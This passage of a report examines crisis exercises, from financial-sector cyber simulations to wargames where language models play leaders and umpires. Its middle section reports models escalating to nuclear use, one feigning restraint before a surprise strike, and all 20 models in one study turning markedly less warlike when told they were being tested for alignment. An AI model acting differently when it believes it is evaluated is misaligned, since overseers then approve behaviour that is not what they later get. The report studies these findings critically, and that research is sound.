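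The 2024 test settled a legal question about what happens when a bank has to prioritise some transactions in an emergency to keep the financial system stable. Other customers might complain that this is unfair, and the FCA confirmed how its principle of treating customers fairly applies to such choices. The FCA could answer because it enforces the principle, whereas the note-taker in a RAND exercise can only record players' legal questions.

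However, regulators mostly try to persuade firms. Why Media reports that the Bank "urged" the boards of financial firms to use the findings of its simulations and stress tests. The FCA, the Bank and the Treasury jointly told firms that they "should consider" automated and AI-enabled defences. The authorities are consulting until February 2027 on cyber risk guidance that explains existing requirements without adding new ones. This approach still has some force because supervisors can enforce the existing requirements, which cover how firms manage operational risks and suppliers.

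The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has much less power over private companies, so about the best result it can expect from an exercise is a procedure that they agree to follow. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024) describes a national exercise on badly configured cloud services, which the agency ran in April 2024 with more than 2,200 participants. In June it held its first tabletop exercise on AI, the one with OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. A second, in September, dealt with an AI incident in the financial sector.

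In January 2025 CISA and its partners published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which drew on both AI exercises. It sets out what companies should tell the agency about a security incident or weakness involving an AI system, and what the agency will do with the information. The playbook is modest, but it is the kind of document that players in RAND's exercises kept asking for, and CISA's players helped to produce it.

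Companies use the playbook voluntarily and often share such information in confidence, so outsiders can't easily tell how much difference it has made. A second exercise would be a better test. Participants could use the playbook to respond to a simulated attack by AI agents on several companies and see whether its instructions still make sense.

On 10 and 11 June 2026, the European Union held the first EU-wide test of its Cyber Blueprint, a general plan for cyber crises from 2025. Digital Watch's *EU tests cyber crisis response for rail and maritime networks* (2026) describes the exercise, Cyber Europe, in which around 5,000 experts dealt with simulated attacks on trains and shipping. By testing a written plan, players can find faults in it, such as a telephone number that nobody answers or a step that takes too long.

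### What a bank tells its supervisor

An exercise is useful to the extent that people admit what they can't do. Officials worry about looking foolish in front of colleagues, but a bank's staff also worry about the regulator taking part. If they reveal that their backups don't work, the regulator will probably follow up afterward, whatever the rules of the exercise say about blame.

A bank could reasonably decide to keep quiet about a weakness. Suppose the weakness would cost £5 million to repair, and there is a 5 percent chance that somebody will exploit it, costing the bank £60 million. The bank's expected loss is £3 million, so it saves money by leaving the weakness alone and won't want the supervisor to hear about it. But if the same attack would also cost other banks and their customers £200 million, their expected loss is another £10 million, and the repair is well worth making for the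 system as a whole. One aim of the Bank's stress tests is to change this calculation by making firms think about their part in the wider system.

Public statements by the industry are weak evidence of its readiness. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that CMORG held a meeting about frontier AI in April 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, and declared the financial sector "prepared". The sector may have been prepared, but CMORG said so before its cloud simulation and well before any stress test on frontier AI. A group of banks convened by their regulator would also find it awkward to say anything else.

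Organisers can make it less risky for firms to be honest by letting an industry group run the simulation, as happened in October, or by publishing themes without naming firms. But with either approach, if the supervisor never learns which bank had the broken backups, it can't make that bank repair them. A possible compromise is to give firms a fixed period, say six months, to repair anything they reveal before supervisors may act on it. A bank that already knew about a serious weakness would gain some time, but the supervisor would at least know that the weakness existed.

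Confidentiality also protects the authorities themselves. In October 2023, Public Safety Canada ran Cy-Phy 23, an exercise for companies and agencies that run critical infrastructure. It published its report the following July, after several delays. The Logic obtained a briefing note about the exercise through an access to information request. The exercise had exposed siloed thinking, misaligned priorities and too much attention to digital defences relative to the physical effects of an attack. An expert told The Logic that there is no point in an exercise that doesn't find weaknesses. The findings from Cy-Phy 23 would be little help to a hacker, but they would help another government plan its own exercise.

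### Powers that stop at the border

Each authority in the May exercise could legally give orders only within its own jurisdiction, although Francis Brooke of the US Treasury says in the G7's announcement, "Cyber threats do not respect borders, and neither can our response." Compliance Alliance describes the G7's principles for joint responses to incidents as flexible enough for each country to adapt. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, made a similar point about frontier AI to the G20 in August. An international exercise can therefore help authorities get to know each other and share contacts, but each country has to turn any lessons into rules itself.

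A second obstacle is that supervisors regulate banks, but banks increasingly rely on computers owned by companies outside the financial sector. In Britain, a parliamentary committee complained in April that the Treasury had not committed to bringing major AI and cloud companies under direct oversight before the end of 2026. By July, cloud providers were facing such oversight, according to PYMNTS's *UK Regulators Put Big Cloud Under Bank-Style Oversight* (2026). Regulators elsewhere have simply invited cloud providers to join exercises. In November 2024, Asia-Pacific regulators and cloud providers rehearsed a large cloud outage together, according to Fintech News Singapore.

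AI developers are harder to bring in. The British oversight regime covers important suppliers to the financial system, but a company doesn't become a bank's supplier because criminals use its model to attack the bank. The company may also have no office in Britain. A supervisor who wanted the developer to cut off the attackers would have to rely on its voluntary cooperation or seek help from another government, and neither would work if the attackers were using an open-weight model. The Bank set up a forum in July to share information about frontier AI. Business Quarter lists regulators, the Treasury, the NCSC and financial firms with access to advanced models among the members, but no AI developers. An exercise could at least establish whether developers would respond when a supervisor contacted them.

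Financial supervisors face the same difficulty with software companies, because they can order a bank to install a security patch but can't order a software company in another country to write one. On 3 December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported a call for European authorities to prepare "quick and dirty" answers to an AI cyber crisis and to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

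## Language models as players and umpires

Large exercises such as Cyber Europe occupy thousands of people for days. A language model can play through a small crisis exercise on its own in less than a minute, so organisers can repeat a game hundreds of times or fill a role they have nobody to play. What they learn depends on whether the model behaves like the people it stands in for, and so far there is little reason to assume it does.

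### How Snow Globe runs a game

Snow Globe is a free, open-source wargame system from IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* describes a game with a moderator, called the "control", and any number of players. Each role is filled by a language model following its own instructions, unless a person takes it over by typing into a web page.

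A game starts with a scenario a few paragraphs long. The organiser can write it or ask the control to draft it. The control can also suggest the main players and prepare injects. Each simulated player then gets a persona, a short description of who they are and what they want. In one game about information technology, the "lawyer" was more likely to mention legal compliance, while the "data scientist" raised concerns about training data.

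The software keeps a history, a list of everything that has happened so far, labelled by who contributed each entry. All players can share one history, or each can have a version with parts left out, so that one government doesn't read another's secret orders. There is no separate map or table of forces, so players can't know that a bridge is down unless the history mentions it.

To get a move, the software sends the model the history, the persona and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" The player answers in ordinary prose. In a team, each member answers separately and a simulated leader merges the answers into one.

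The control then receives every player's plan, with the instruction "Weave these plans into a cohesive narrative of what happens in the next month." Real crises also include events that no leader ordered, such as riots. The designers found that adding "Include unexpected consequences" could produce these. The control's account goes into the history and the next turn begins. Afterwards, the organiser can ask the control for a summary or for answers to specific questions, such as whether anyone consulted a lawyer or what lesson to draw from the game.

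The turn below is a shortened version of an example that the designers published.

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Azuristan and Crimsonia both have nuclear weapons. Tyriana, a province of Azuristan where most people are ethnic Crimsonians, declares independence and asks Crimsonia for help. |
| Personas | Both leaders are "doves" who want to avoid war at all costs. |
| Azuristan's move | Open talks, offer Tyriana investment and tax breaks, send more troops to the border. |
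| Crimsonia's move | Support Tyriana, propose mediation, keep the army ready but restrained. |
| Umpire's account | Both leaders carry out their plans, and Crimsonia strengthens its army without raising tensions. Unexpectedly, several Tyrianan leaders defect to Azuristan. Ethnic tensions flare up elsewhere in both countries. |

The defections are the kind of twist a good human umpire might invent. But the umpire avoided the hardest ruling. Crimsonia's premier hoped to prepare the army without alarming anyone, and the umpire simply reported that this was what happened. Azuristan was moving troops to the border in the same month, so the game should surely have been about whether either side took fright. The umpire also left out whether the tax breaks persuaded anybody.

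The designers report that the umpire's accounts often repeat themselves from one turn to the next or attribute plans to players who never made them. Such invention, called hallucination, is usually a defect, but the designers argue that a model that never hallucinated would make a worse umpire, because an umpire has to make up plausible events. That is reasonable for events outside the players' control, such as weather and riots, but the umpire should not invent decisions that belong to players, such as a president's orders.

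### A broken finger and a breakaway province

IQT Labs demonstrated the system with two games. One was HAIWIRE, its tabletop exercise about accidents involving AI, in which players draw an incident at random and then a series of injects. In the published example, a company's chess-playing robot has broken its seven-year-old opponent's finger at a tournament. A single simulated player, representing the company's whole management, promised an apology, medical support, an investigation and, if the robot proved faulty, a recall. In the inject that followed, employees were furious that they had learned about the accident from outside the company. The player promised open forums and better communication.

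This is all sensible, and requires nobody to give anything up. In a real meeting, a lawyer might have objected that an apology could amount to admitting liability, and the finance director might have asked what a recall would cost. A human group takes 20 minutes or more to play the same game, and presumably spends much of that time on such arguments. The simulated version could still be useful as a first draft of a checklist for people to criticise.

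The other demonstration was the crisis over Tyriana. The designers gave each leader either the dove persona or a hawk persona and ran each combination 20 times. Each run had a single move covering one year. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two doves, 4 of 20 when only Crimsonia's leader was a hawk, and 14 of 20 with two hawks.

The designers take this as a sign of realism, because the leaders' personalities affected the outcome. They caution against trusting the exact frequencies. With so few runs, the difference between one war and four could easily be chance, though the difference between one and 14 is too large for that. But the hawks were instructed to pursue their goal even if it required starting a war, so the result mainly shows that the model follows instructions. A simulated player needs to do that, but it doesn't make the player resemble a real president.

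### Six players and their AI assistants

The CIA and In-Q-Tel have also used Snow Globe in a game where people made the decisions and models advised them. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes a game from April 2025 in which six people planned a response to a geopolitical crisis. They could choose among six personalities for their assistants: Pacifist, Aggressor, Tactician, Strategist, Detail Oriented and Big Picture.

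An earlier trial had gone less well. The organisers had asked players what kind of assistant they wanted and built one for each, but the assistants behaved much alike. The trial used Mistral 7B, a model small enough to run on the organisers' own computers. Players who were probably used to ChatGPT asked it about current events, and some became frustrated when it couldn't help. In testing, the model also tended to recommend negotiation even when its persona called for something else. For the April game, the organisers switched to the much larger GPT-4o and handed out a guide with sample prompts.

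A government can keep a wargame scenario secret by running a small model on a local machine, but a larger model plays its role better and often runs on its developer's computers.

In April, the players used their assistants to understand the scenario, look up facts, compare options and draft recommendations. They rated the game 4.25 out of 5 on average, and everyone who answered the survey thought their assistant "seemed accurate". Three-quarters said it had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Probably only four of the six players answered, since three-quarters of six isn't a whole number. Two of the article's authors work at IQT Labs, which built the system.

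The chat logs are more informative than the survey. Only one player, who had far more experience writing prompts than the others, asked the assistant for its sources and reasoning. Intelligence officers who accept an assistant's facts without asking where they came from may eventually pass a false one to a minister, and it's much better to discover this habit in a game. This kind of practice is probably the safest use of these systems, because it works even if the simulated crisis is unrealistic.

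### A thousand runs of one model

Human wargames are expensive, and few people outside government see them. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that wider access to AI tools would bring academics, civil servants and concerned citizens into debates about foreign policy. A city council that can't get a former defence minister to spend a day on its flood plan could at least have a model play that role.

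League and Dawson (2026) point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that models let an organiser run hundreds of games in hours instead of dozens over months, and keep a fuller record of them. The organiser can change one line of a persona and keep everything else the same, which is impossible with people. League and Dawson are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and they want wargames to become more like scientific experiments.

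Running a wargame more times doesn't correct a model's bias. Suppose real officials would start a war in 10 percent of crises of some kind, and a model playing them does so in 30 percent. After 20 runs, the organiser would estimate about 30 percent, give or take 20 points, so the true figure would still be within the margin. After 2,000 runs, the margin would shrink to 2 points, and the organiser would wrongly rule out the true figure.

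Human players' individual oddities partly cancel out, and some of them are what the organiser wanted to see. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a model able to mirror human decisions could capture how weird people are. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) provides some evidence for this from a subject close to that of *Intelligence Rising*. It had frontier models play simplified races to develop AI and compared them with published results from people. The models' play differed but tended towards extreme strategies, and people were more varied. An organiser who filled all four teams of *Intelligence Rising* with one model might therefore see a narrower range of endings than the 43 human games produced.

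In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026), who both study nuclear strategy with wargames, object to replacing players with models. They call it a "category error" to treat games between models as wargames, because a wargame is a way of studying human judgement and these games produce data about models. Panda and Reddie would rather use AI to write scenarios, prepare answers to questions players are likely to ask, help the umpire judge unusual moves, and search hundreds of pages of notes after the game. People can check most of that work. For similar reasons, Defense One (2025) considers AI fairly safe for designing games on familiar subjects but much riskier on poorly understood ones, which are the subjects governments most want games about.

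League and Dawson agree with these uses but not with the definition. They argue that if officials will soon make decisions with AI advisers, researchers who leave the advisers out of a game are studying the wrong decision-maker. They therefore consider data about models worth having for its own sake.

### Models in a nuclear crisis

Early results were alarming. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), language models played simulated nations that chose daily from 27 kinds of action. According to Stanford HAI's policy brief on the experiment, the five models tested showed escalatory behaviour that was hard to predict. In another experiment that year, models were significantly more aggressive than 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Developers have since replaced the models several times,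 so these results are now of historical interest.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once.

Each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 or so possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described in words, without numbers. Occasionally the software replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew.

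| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Went as far as threatening strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95 percent of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller ones intended for the battlefield. The percentages in the last column come from small samples, since each model played only 14 times, counting its game against itself as two. Gemini's 7 percent is one game in which it deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2's 14 percent is two games in which it chose a less extreme action and the accident rule turned that action into all-out war.

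GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in scenarios with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against its rivals. With one, it used them every time and won three-quarters of those games. In one game it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, then launched a large nuclear attack on the nineteenth. Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios could have contributed.

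No model ever chose any of the eight available actions that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minor concession to surrender. The most accommodating move any model made was to return to the starting position, in about 7 percent of choices. Payne suggests that training may make capitulation harder to learn than escalation, or that models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's design may also have contributed, since every game ended with a winner and a loser, while real governments sometimes settle a dispute in a way that lets both claim to have won.

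Language models give milder answers to a simpler question, even when a wider range of them is tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to launch a full-scale war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompt described five features of the war as low or high, giving 32 possible wars: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model judged each war ten times with each of two versions of the prompt, for a total of 12,800 judgements. The second version began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

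The average score fell from 20.72 without that sentence to 7.29 with it. All 20 models became less willing to go to war. The smallest drop was about 5 points, and the largest took Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 26.83 to almost zero. The chance of success appeared to have the most influence on 17 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths appeared to have the most influence on 12 with it. This happened mainly because success and domestic support lost influence, as there was no clear general rise in the influence of civilian deaths.

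Chupilkin used one very blunt sentence, and real tests are usually subtler. He also says the result doesn't show that any model was being deceptive. But if an organiser checks a simulated president before a game and the check looks like a test, they may approve a more peaceful president than the one who later plays.

Organisers can make models less warlike. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that two simple changes an ordinary user could make reduced escalation in a 14-day game with 27 possible actions a day. The researchers tested only one model, a small one without safety training, which they chose because they expected it to escalate a lot. They also didn't measure whether the simulated nations achieved their aims, so a nation that avoided escalation by giving in to every threat would have looked like a success.

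### Nobody knows where the escalation comes from

League and Dawson expected their AI players to escalate. They put two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, into a military crisis over an old border dispute and let each choose its own objectives. The states avoided war, though they staged some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The states avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red had an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were soon launched.

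Models may escalate because of the goals they are given in the game. Panda and Reddie instead point to the text models are trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, while much less has been written about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts for private meetings that are missing from that text. Payne puts more weight on the models themselves and how developers train them.

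League and Dawson don't claim to have settled this. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Players described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, and in the first two versions they also set their own goals. Either difference could have affected the results. For example, a menu that lists a dozen kinds of nuclear action may make nuclear action seem normal.

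The Tyriana demonstration fits the goal-based explanation, although nobody designed it to test that. Its players also described their own moves, and changing their goals raised the rate of war from 1 in 20 to 14 in 20. But a hawk with permission to start a war is a cruder case than Red, whose instructions apparently said nothing about how to win.

The explanations are also compatible. A model may have learned from its training text that states get what they want by making threats, but make threats itself only when someone gives it a goal.

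League and Dawson propose an experiment that would separate some of these causes. It would use one scenario and one fixed version of one model, and vary whether players have set goals and whether they choose from a menu. Running each of the four combinations 50 times would take 200 runs. If nuclear use is common whenever players have set goals and rare otherwise, the goals are responsible. If the menu makes the difference, menus partly explain many earlier results. If all four combinations escalate, the model itself becomes a more likely cause, but the experiment couldn't show whether the books it was trained on or its later training was responsible.

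Testing whether a model's unsafe behaviour in a wargame comes from the goal it was given or from the model itself would be cheap, and governments should want to know. If the goal is the cause, officials can make an AI adviser safer by being careful about what they ask of it, but if the cause is in the model, careful instructions may not be enough.

### The demand for a safety case

Matlin and Riedl (2026) argue in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it is auditable if an outsider can check it.

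Matlin and Riedl are mainly concerned with open-ended games. An earlier review, *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), sorted 100 studies of AI in wargames by how much freedom the players and umpires had. A model playing chess can make a bad move but can't change what the move does, whereas in a game like Snow Globe, a model's words determine both what a leader tries to do and what then happens in the simulated world. Matlin and Riedl list five ways this can go wrong. The examples here come from the games above and from the imaginary hospital attack.

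In **decision laundering**, a game makes somebody's preference look like a finding. For example, a minister who already wants the power to disconnect hospitals could run the game 500 times with obedient personas for the hospital managers, then tell parliament that disconnection worked in 80 percent of simulations.

**Adjudication opacity** means that nobody can tell why the umpire made a particular ruling. The umpire ruled that Crimsonia's army grew without alarming its neighbour, and no rule, dice roll or estimate of the odds explains why. The organiser can ask the model to explain the ruling, but it may give a plausible explanation that is unrelated to how it decided.

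**Role collapse** occurs when the players stop acting like different people. The small model in the CIA's trials drifted towards negotiation whichever role it played. In the hospital game, the ministry, the developer and the criminals might all sound like the same helpful consultant.

An umpire can make a crisis worse even when the players behave with restraint. For example, an umpire instructed to include unexpected consequences might add a border shooting that both leaders then have to respond to. Payne's accident rule also made crises worse, but it did so openly, so he could separate the accidents from the players' choices. That is much harder when the umpire's account is a flowing narrative.

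A language model shows a failure of strategic imagination when it replays what it has read. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. This may be the most serious failure for games about AI, because the crisis that the government wants to prepare for has never happened.

Matlin and Riedl say that ordinary benchmarks can't provide enough evidence to justify relying on these simulations. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) suggests requirements that depend on how the results will be used. Someone who only wants ideas should check whether the results hold when the wording, random starting point or model changes. Someone who claims to know why a result occurred should also try other plausible designs. Advice on policy needs broader tests and more precision. By that standard, the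 demonstration with Tyriana is a source of ideas, and League and Dawson's game is a source of one good hypothesis.

Matlin and Riedl do think open-ended games are useful today for testing AI agents that could influence real decisions. A ministry that plans to give its crisis team an AI adviser should first test it in fifty invented crises. The tests could expose problems, though passing them wouldn't prove the adviser safe. The advice is timely because NATO and others are already trying out AI in their games.

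### Human umpires never had one

The best reply to Matlin and Riedl's complaint about opacity is that human umpires don't meet this standard either, so the complaint is partly about wargaming itself. A retired general who rules that a blockade fails may be unable to explain why, and might rule differently on another occasion. Nobody asks the general for an auditable safety case, and ministries have long acted on such games. League and Dawson say that AI should have to match human play, not be perfect.

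AI umpires are easier to check than human ones. Epstein could measure how consistent his were by having them rule on the same actions twice. This would be hard to do with a general, who would remember the first rulings and probably defend them.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants to ban AI umpires, but a weaker one to Matlin and Riedl, who are asking for a check, because it shows that the check is possible. There are also two reasons to be stricter with a model than with a general. First, a general's prejudices affect only the games they umpire, but if ten ministries use the same model, its prejudices affect all ten games, and when the results agree, the ministries will take that for confirmation. Second, people trust numbers more than they should. A minister who hears that the umpire thought the plan would fail will ask who the umpire was, but may not ask when told that the plan failed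 in 940 of 1,000 simulations.

A cautious organiser could have the model propose each ruling, with its reasons and odds, and have a human umpire accept or change it. After twenty sensible rulings, the umpire may stop reading them. To check for this, the organiser could occasionally insert an obviously wrong ruling, such as one that moves a ship across land, and see whether the umpire approves it.

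## Military exercises that use AI

In November 2025 two organisations tried language models in military wargames and published an account of what went wrong. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway used them mainly as umpires and assistants, while an institute at George Mason University in Virginia had one play Russia. Since then the US military has adopted AI much faster, including in an actual war, where a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

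### Frontlines of Rasputitsa

The Joint Warfare Centre, which trains the staff of NATO headquarters, held its first experiment with an AI-enabled wargame, *Frontlines of Rasputitsa*, on 28 November 2025. According to its *From Strategy to Code* (2025), the centre wanted to find out whether people and AI can work together in military wargaming, and what it would need before using AI in its own training and planning.

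In a three-phase trial, the centre used language models to apply the rules, help players, run one side without a person, and write scenarios.

| Phase | Work given to the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | Play a complete wargame | A coherent story, with critical failures of procedure |
| People and AI, first run | Help to umpire, explain the rules, interpret what people meant | Good at teaching the rules, poor at carrying them out accurately |
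| People and AI, second run | The same, with the rules in a structured format | Much better compliance with the rules and clearer rulings |

People seem to have kept the final decisions in the last two phases, since the centre describes the AI's part there as support.

The centre gives no examples of the failures, but one might be a tank battalion that gets stuck in mud on Monday and captures a bridge on Tuesday, in an account that reads so well that nobody notices the broken rule. A structured format makes this less likely. The model gets an entry with the terrain, the type of vehicle and the distance it may move, rather than a paragraph about how vehicles struggle in mud.

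Results apparently improved in the third phase because people prepared the rules better, which any organiser could copy. But everyone had also had a practice run by then, and the size of the improvement is unknown because the centre published no error counts. Testing every job at once also makes it hard to tell which job caused a given failure.

The remedy would help less in a game about an AI crisis, which has few detailed rules to put into a structured format.

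### An AI plays Russia

The National Security Institute at George Mason University wanted to know whether an ordinary chatbot could stand in for an adversary. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game in which 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries played the alliance, and ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model, played its adversary.

In the scenario, Russia has anchored a drilling platform near the Arctic islands of Svalbard, in waters where Norway has exclusive economic rights, and sent warships to escort it. NATO has to decide whether this is a commercial venture or a military encroachment. Both sides made their opening moves at the same time and then responded to each other. Wolfe gives two figures for the period the five turns covered, one day and five days.

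In each turn, the countries wrote down their own priorities and then had 30 minutes to agree on a response. If they couldn't find a majority, the alliance did nothing, though individual countries could still act. Reaching a decision was easier than in real life, because NATO decides by consensus and a single government can block a decision. A gamemaster checked the AI's moves for obvious errors but didn't rewrite them.

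The institute used only written instructions to make the AI act as Russia. Each turn, the AI had to weigh Russia's priorities, the influence of its institutions and the risk of escalation, then make one national decision, which could include several actions. The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia later identified what the instructions lacked.

| Part of the instructions | What the AI received | What reviewers found missing |
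|---|---|---|
| Goals | Weighted Russian priorities | A specific aim for this crisis |
| Institutions | Weights for the Putin regime (the largest), ministries and two intelligence services | Military intelligence, corruption and poor communication |
| Leadership | An order to act as an apparatus under Putin and the Security Council | Putin's own fears, habits and appetite for risk |
| Escalation | A penalty for risky moves | Sharp swings after a humiliation or a show of NATO strength |
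| Reasons | A request for two or three sentences on strategy | The alternatives the AI had rejected, and why |

The escalation penalty was the average of three risks: NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. An average is an odd way to measure this danger because two low risks can offset a high one. For example, if each risk were scored from 0 to 1, a move that scored 0.9 for NATO retaliation and 0.15 for each of the other two would have a penalty of 0.4. A move that scored 0.4 on all three would have the same penalty, although the first move would probably bring a fight with NATO.

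The instructions also let events change the weights, but only slightly. For instance, the Ministry of Defence gained 0.1 each time NATO used force. If the ministry began at 0.2 and the Putin regime at 0.4, NATO would have to use force twice in a five-turn game to make their weights equal. Wolfe found that these adjustments made no meaningful difference to how the AI behaved.

### Did it act like a state?

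The AI was a difficult opponent for the attachés. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coastguard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression and used underwater operations that Russia could deny. Some attachés wanted to keep pressing, while others feared losing the public argument. The attachés and the specialists recognised this mixture of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable action from real Russian behaviour.

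They were less convinced by the AI's calm. It never made a nuclear threat, never approached another leader privately, and never overreacted. One specialist said it was logical and measured, which the Kremlin is not always considered to be. The state it ran also worked too smoothly, without the supply problems and misleading reports from subordinates that hamper Russia's real operations. Some participants felt that the AI would have kept increasing the pressure whatever NATO did.

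The AI therefore acted like a state with good staff work but no leader. Wolfe attributes this partly to the text that models learn from and partly to the instructions, which penalised escalation and so rewarded caution. The penalty probably also produced some of the behaviour that reviewers found realistic, because an AI that must apply pressure without starting a war has to rely on deniable moves. In nearly all of Payne's nuclear games, where models had no such penalty, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons.

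The AI also got facts wrong. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't export to Poland. It declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform, citing a 1974 convention on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for one.

Wolfe lists that citation among the AI's errors, but elsewhere credits the AI with inventing a legal framework that forced the allies to debate how to respond. The citation and the framework appear to be the same move. The AI may have made a bad legal claim on purpose, as a government well might, or it may just have misremembered the treaty. Its stated reasons described what its moves would achieve, not why it preferred them, so nobody could tell which had happened.

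No human team played Russia for comparison, and the attachés knew they were facing an AI. A better test would have a Russia specialist play the same five turns, then show both sets of moves, unlabeled, to other specialists. If they couldn't tell which moves were the AI's, that would be stronger evidence than agreement that an AI's moves looked plausible.

### What armed forces want from these games

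AI wargames could give young officers more practice. A large wargame takes a lot of organising, so a cadet may play only a few. *Tactical decision games*, which are short written problems, are easier to run, but they usually stop after one decision and need an instructor with time to respond. *Designing A Generative AI Platform For Tactical Training Of Junior Officers* proposes software that would let a cadet play alone, over several rounds, as often as they like.

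The cadet would receive orders and maps, make a decision, and then face the resulting situation. One language model would act as referee and track the true state of the battle, while a second would play the enemy and see only what that enemy could have observed, so that it could not cheat. Afterwards the cadet would get personal feedback comparing their decisions with official doctrine. To limit invented rulings, the proposal calls for fixed rules, a log of every step and human review.

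The proposal compares the result to muscle memory, and the main risk is that repetition can also instill bad habits. A cadet who plays 200 times against an enemy that never panics will get very good at beating calm enemies, but not necessarily ones that panic. Cadets could also learn that doctrine is always right if the feedback rewards them for following it.

Armed forces also want to test plans more quickly, and the US Air Force is spending money on this. A third possible use is to teach commanders how far to rely on AI advice. Neither of the November trials did this. *Frontlines of Rasputitsa* tested whether AI could help run a game, and the Arctic game tested whether AI could be a believable enemy. A commander could have done well in either without having to notice that an AI adviser was wrong.

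### WarMatrix and the rest of the US effort

WarMatrix is an AI-enabled simulation platform that the US Air Force built with the software company Code Metal. In August 2026, Code Metal (2026) announced an $80 million agreement to develop it further. The AI is meant to coordinate older simulations that the military already trusts, such as AFSIM. According to Intelligence Community News' *Code Metal secures DoW contract*, staff should be able to develop and evaluate courses of action in hours instead of months, for planning, education and other uses.

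This design is more cautious than letting a language model make up the results, because engineers can check AFSIM's calculation of whether a missile hits. But a combat simulation can't determine how Beijing would respond to the missile. The promise about speed comes from the company itself.

Speed also lets a staff test more plans, and the more it tests, the more likely it is to choose one that benefits from the simulation's mistakes. Suppose all the plans are equally good, and the simulation's score for each is equally likely to be wrong by any amount up to 10 points in either direction. The highest score will on average be 5 points too high if the staff tests three plans, and almost 10 points too high if it tests 300. The staff should therefore test the winning plan again by some other method.

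The Air Force has yet to carry out most of its wider plans. In November 2025 it asked companies for AI agents that could represent "every entity" in a wargame and play against people, against each other or on mixed teams. A year later, Losey (2026) reported in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force department's studies and analysis, intended to use the same AI tools for American forces and for the enemy. He thought AI personas of commanders might help represent the confusion of war, which his staff don't really know how to include.

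Reviewers found that the Arctic game lacked personas. These may be hardest to build for China, which hasn't recently fought a major war that Americans could study. Niewood accepts that adversaries may think differently. But if both sides of a game use the same tools, the simulated enemy could easily plan as an American would, only with Chinese equipment.

Other services are also experimenting with AI. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 16)* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) lists a Marine Corps tournament between humans and AI, the use of AI in wargames that evaluate officers, and the US Naval War College's first conference on AI in wargaming. Evaluating officers is the most sensitive of these activities, because an odd ruling by an AI referee could affect an officer's career.

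### Why the Pentagon may not be ready

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that the main obstacles are organisational. ARI's *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn’t Ready* opens with an imaginary game at the Pentagon, which it presents as typical. The invited generals send substitutes, who learn a great deal, but the report gets lost in a pile of documents for the Secretary of War.

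It describes four barriers. Each service runs its own games and keeps its own data, although a real crisis would involve several services and civilian departments. Wargaming has few qualifications or careers, and few people know both wargames and AI. Classified games still rely on maps and cardboard counters, which leave little data for an AI to use. The department doesn't systematically check whether its wargames improve anything, so players may carry false lessons back to their jobs.

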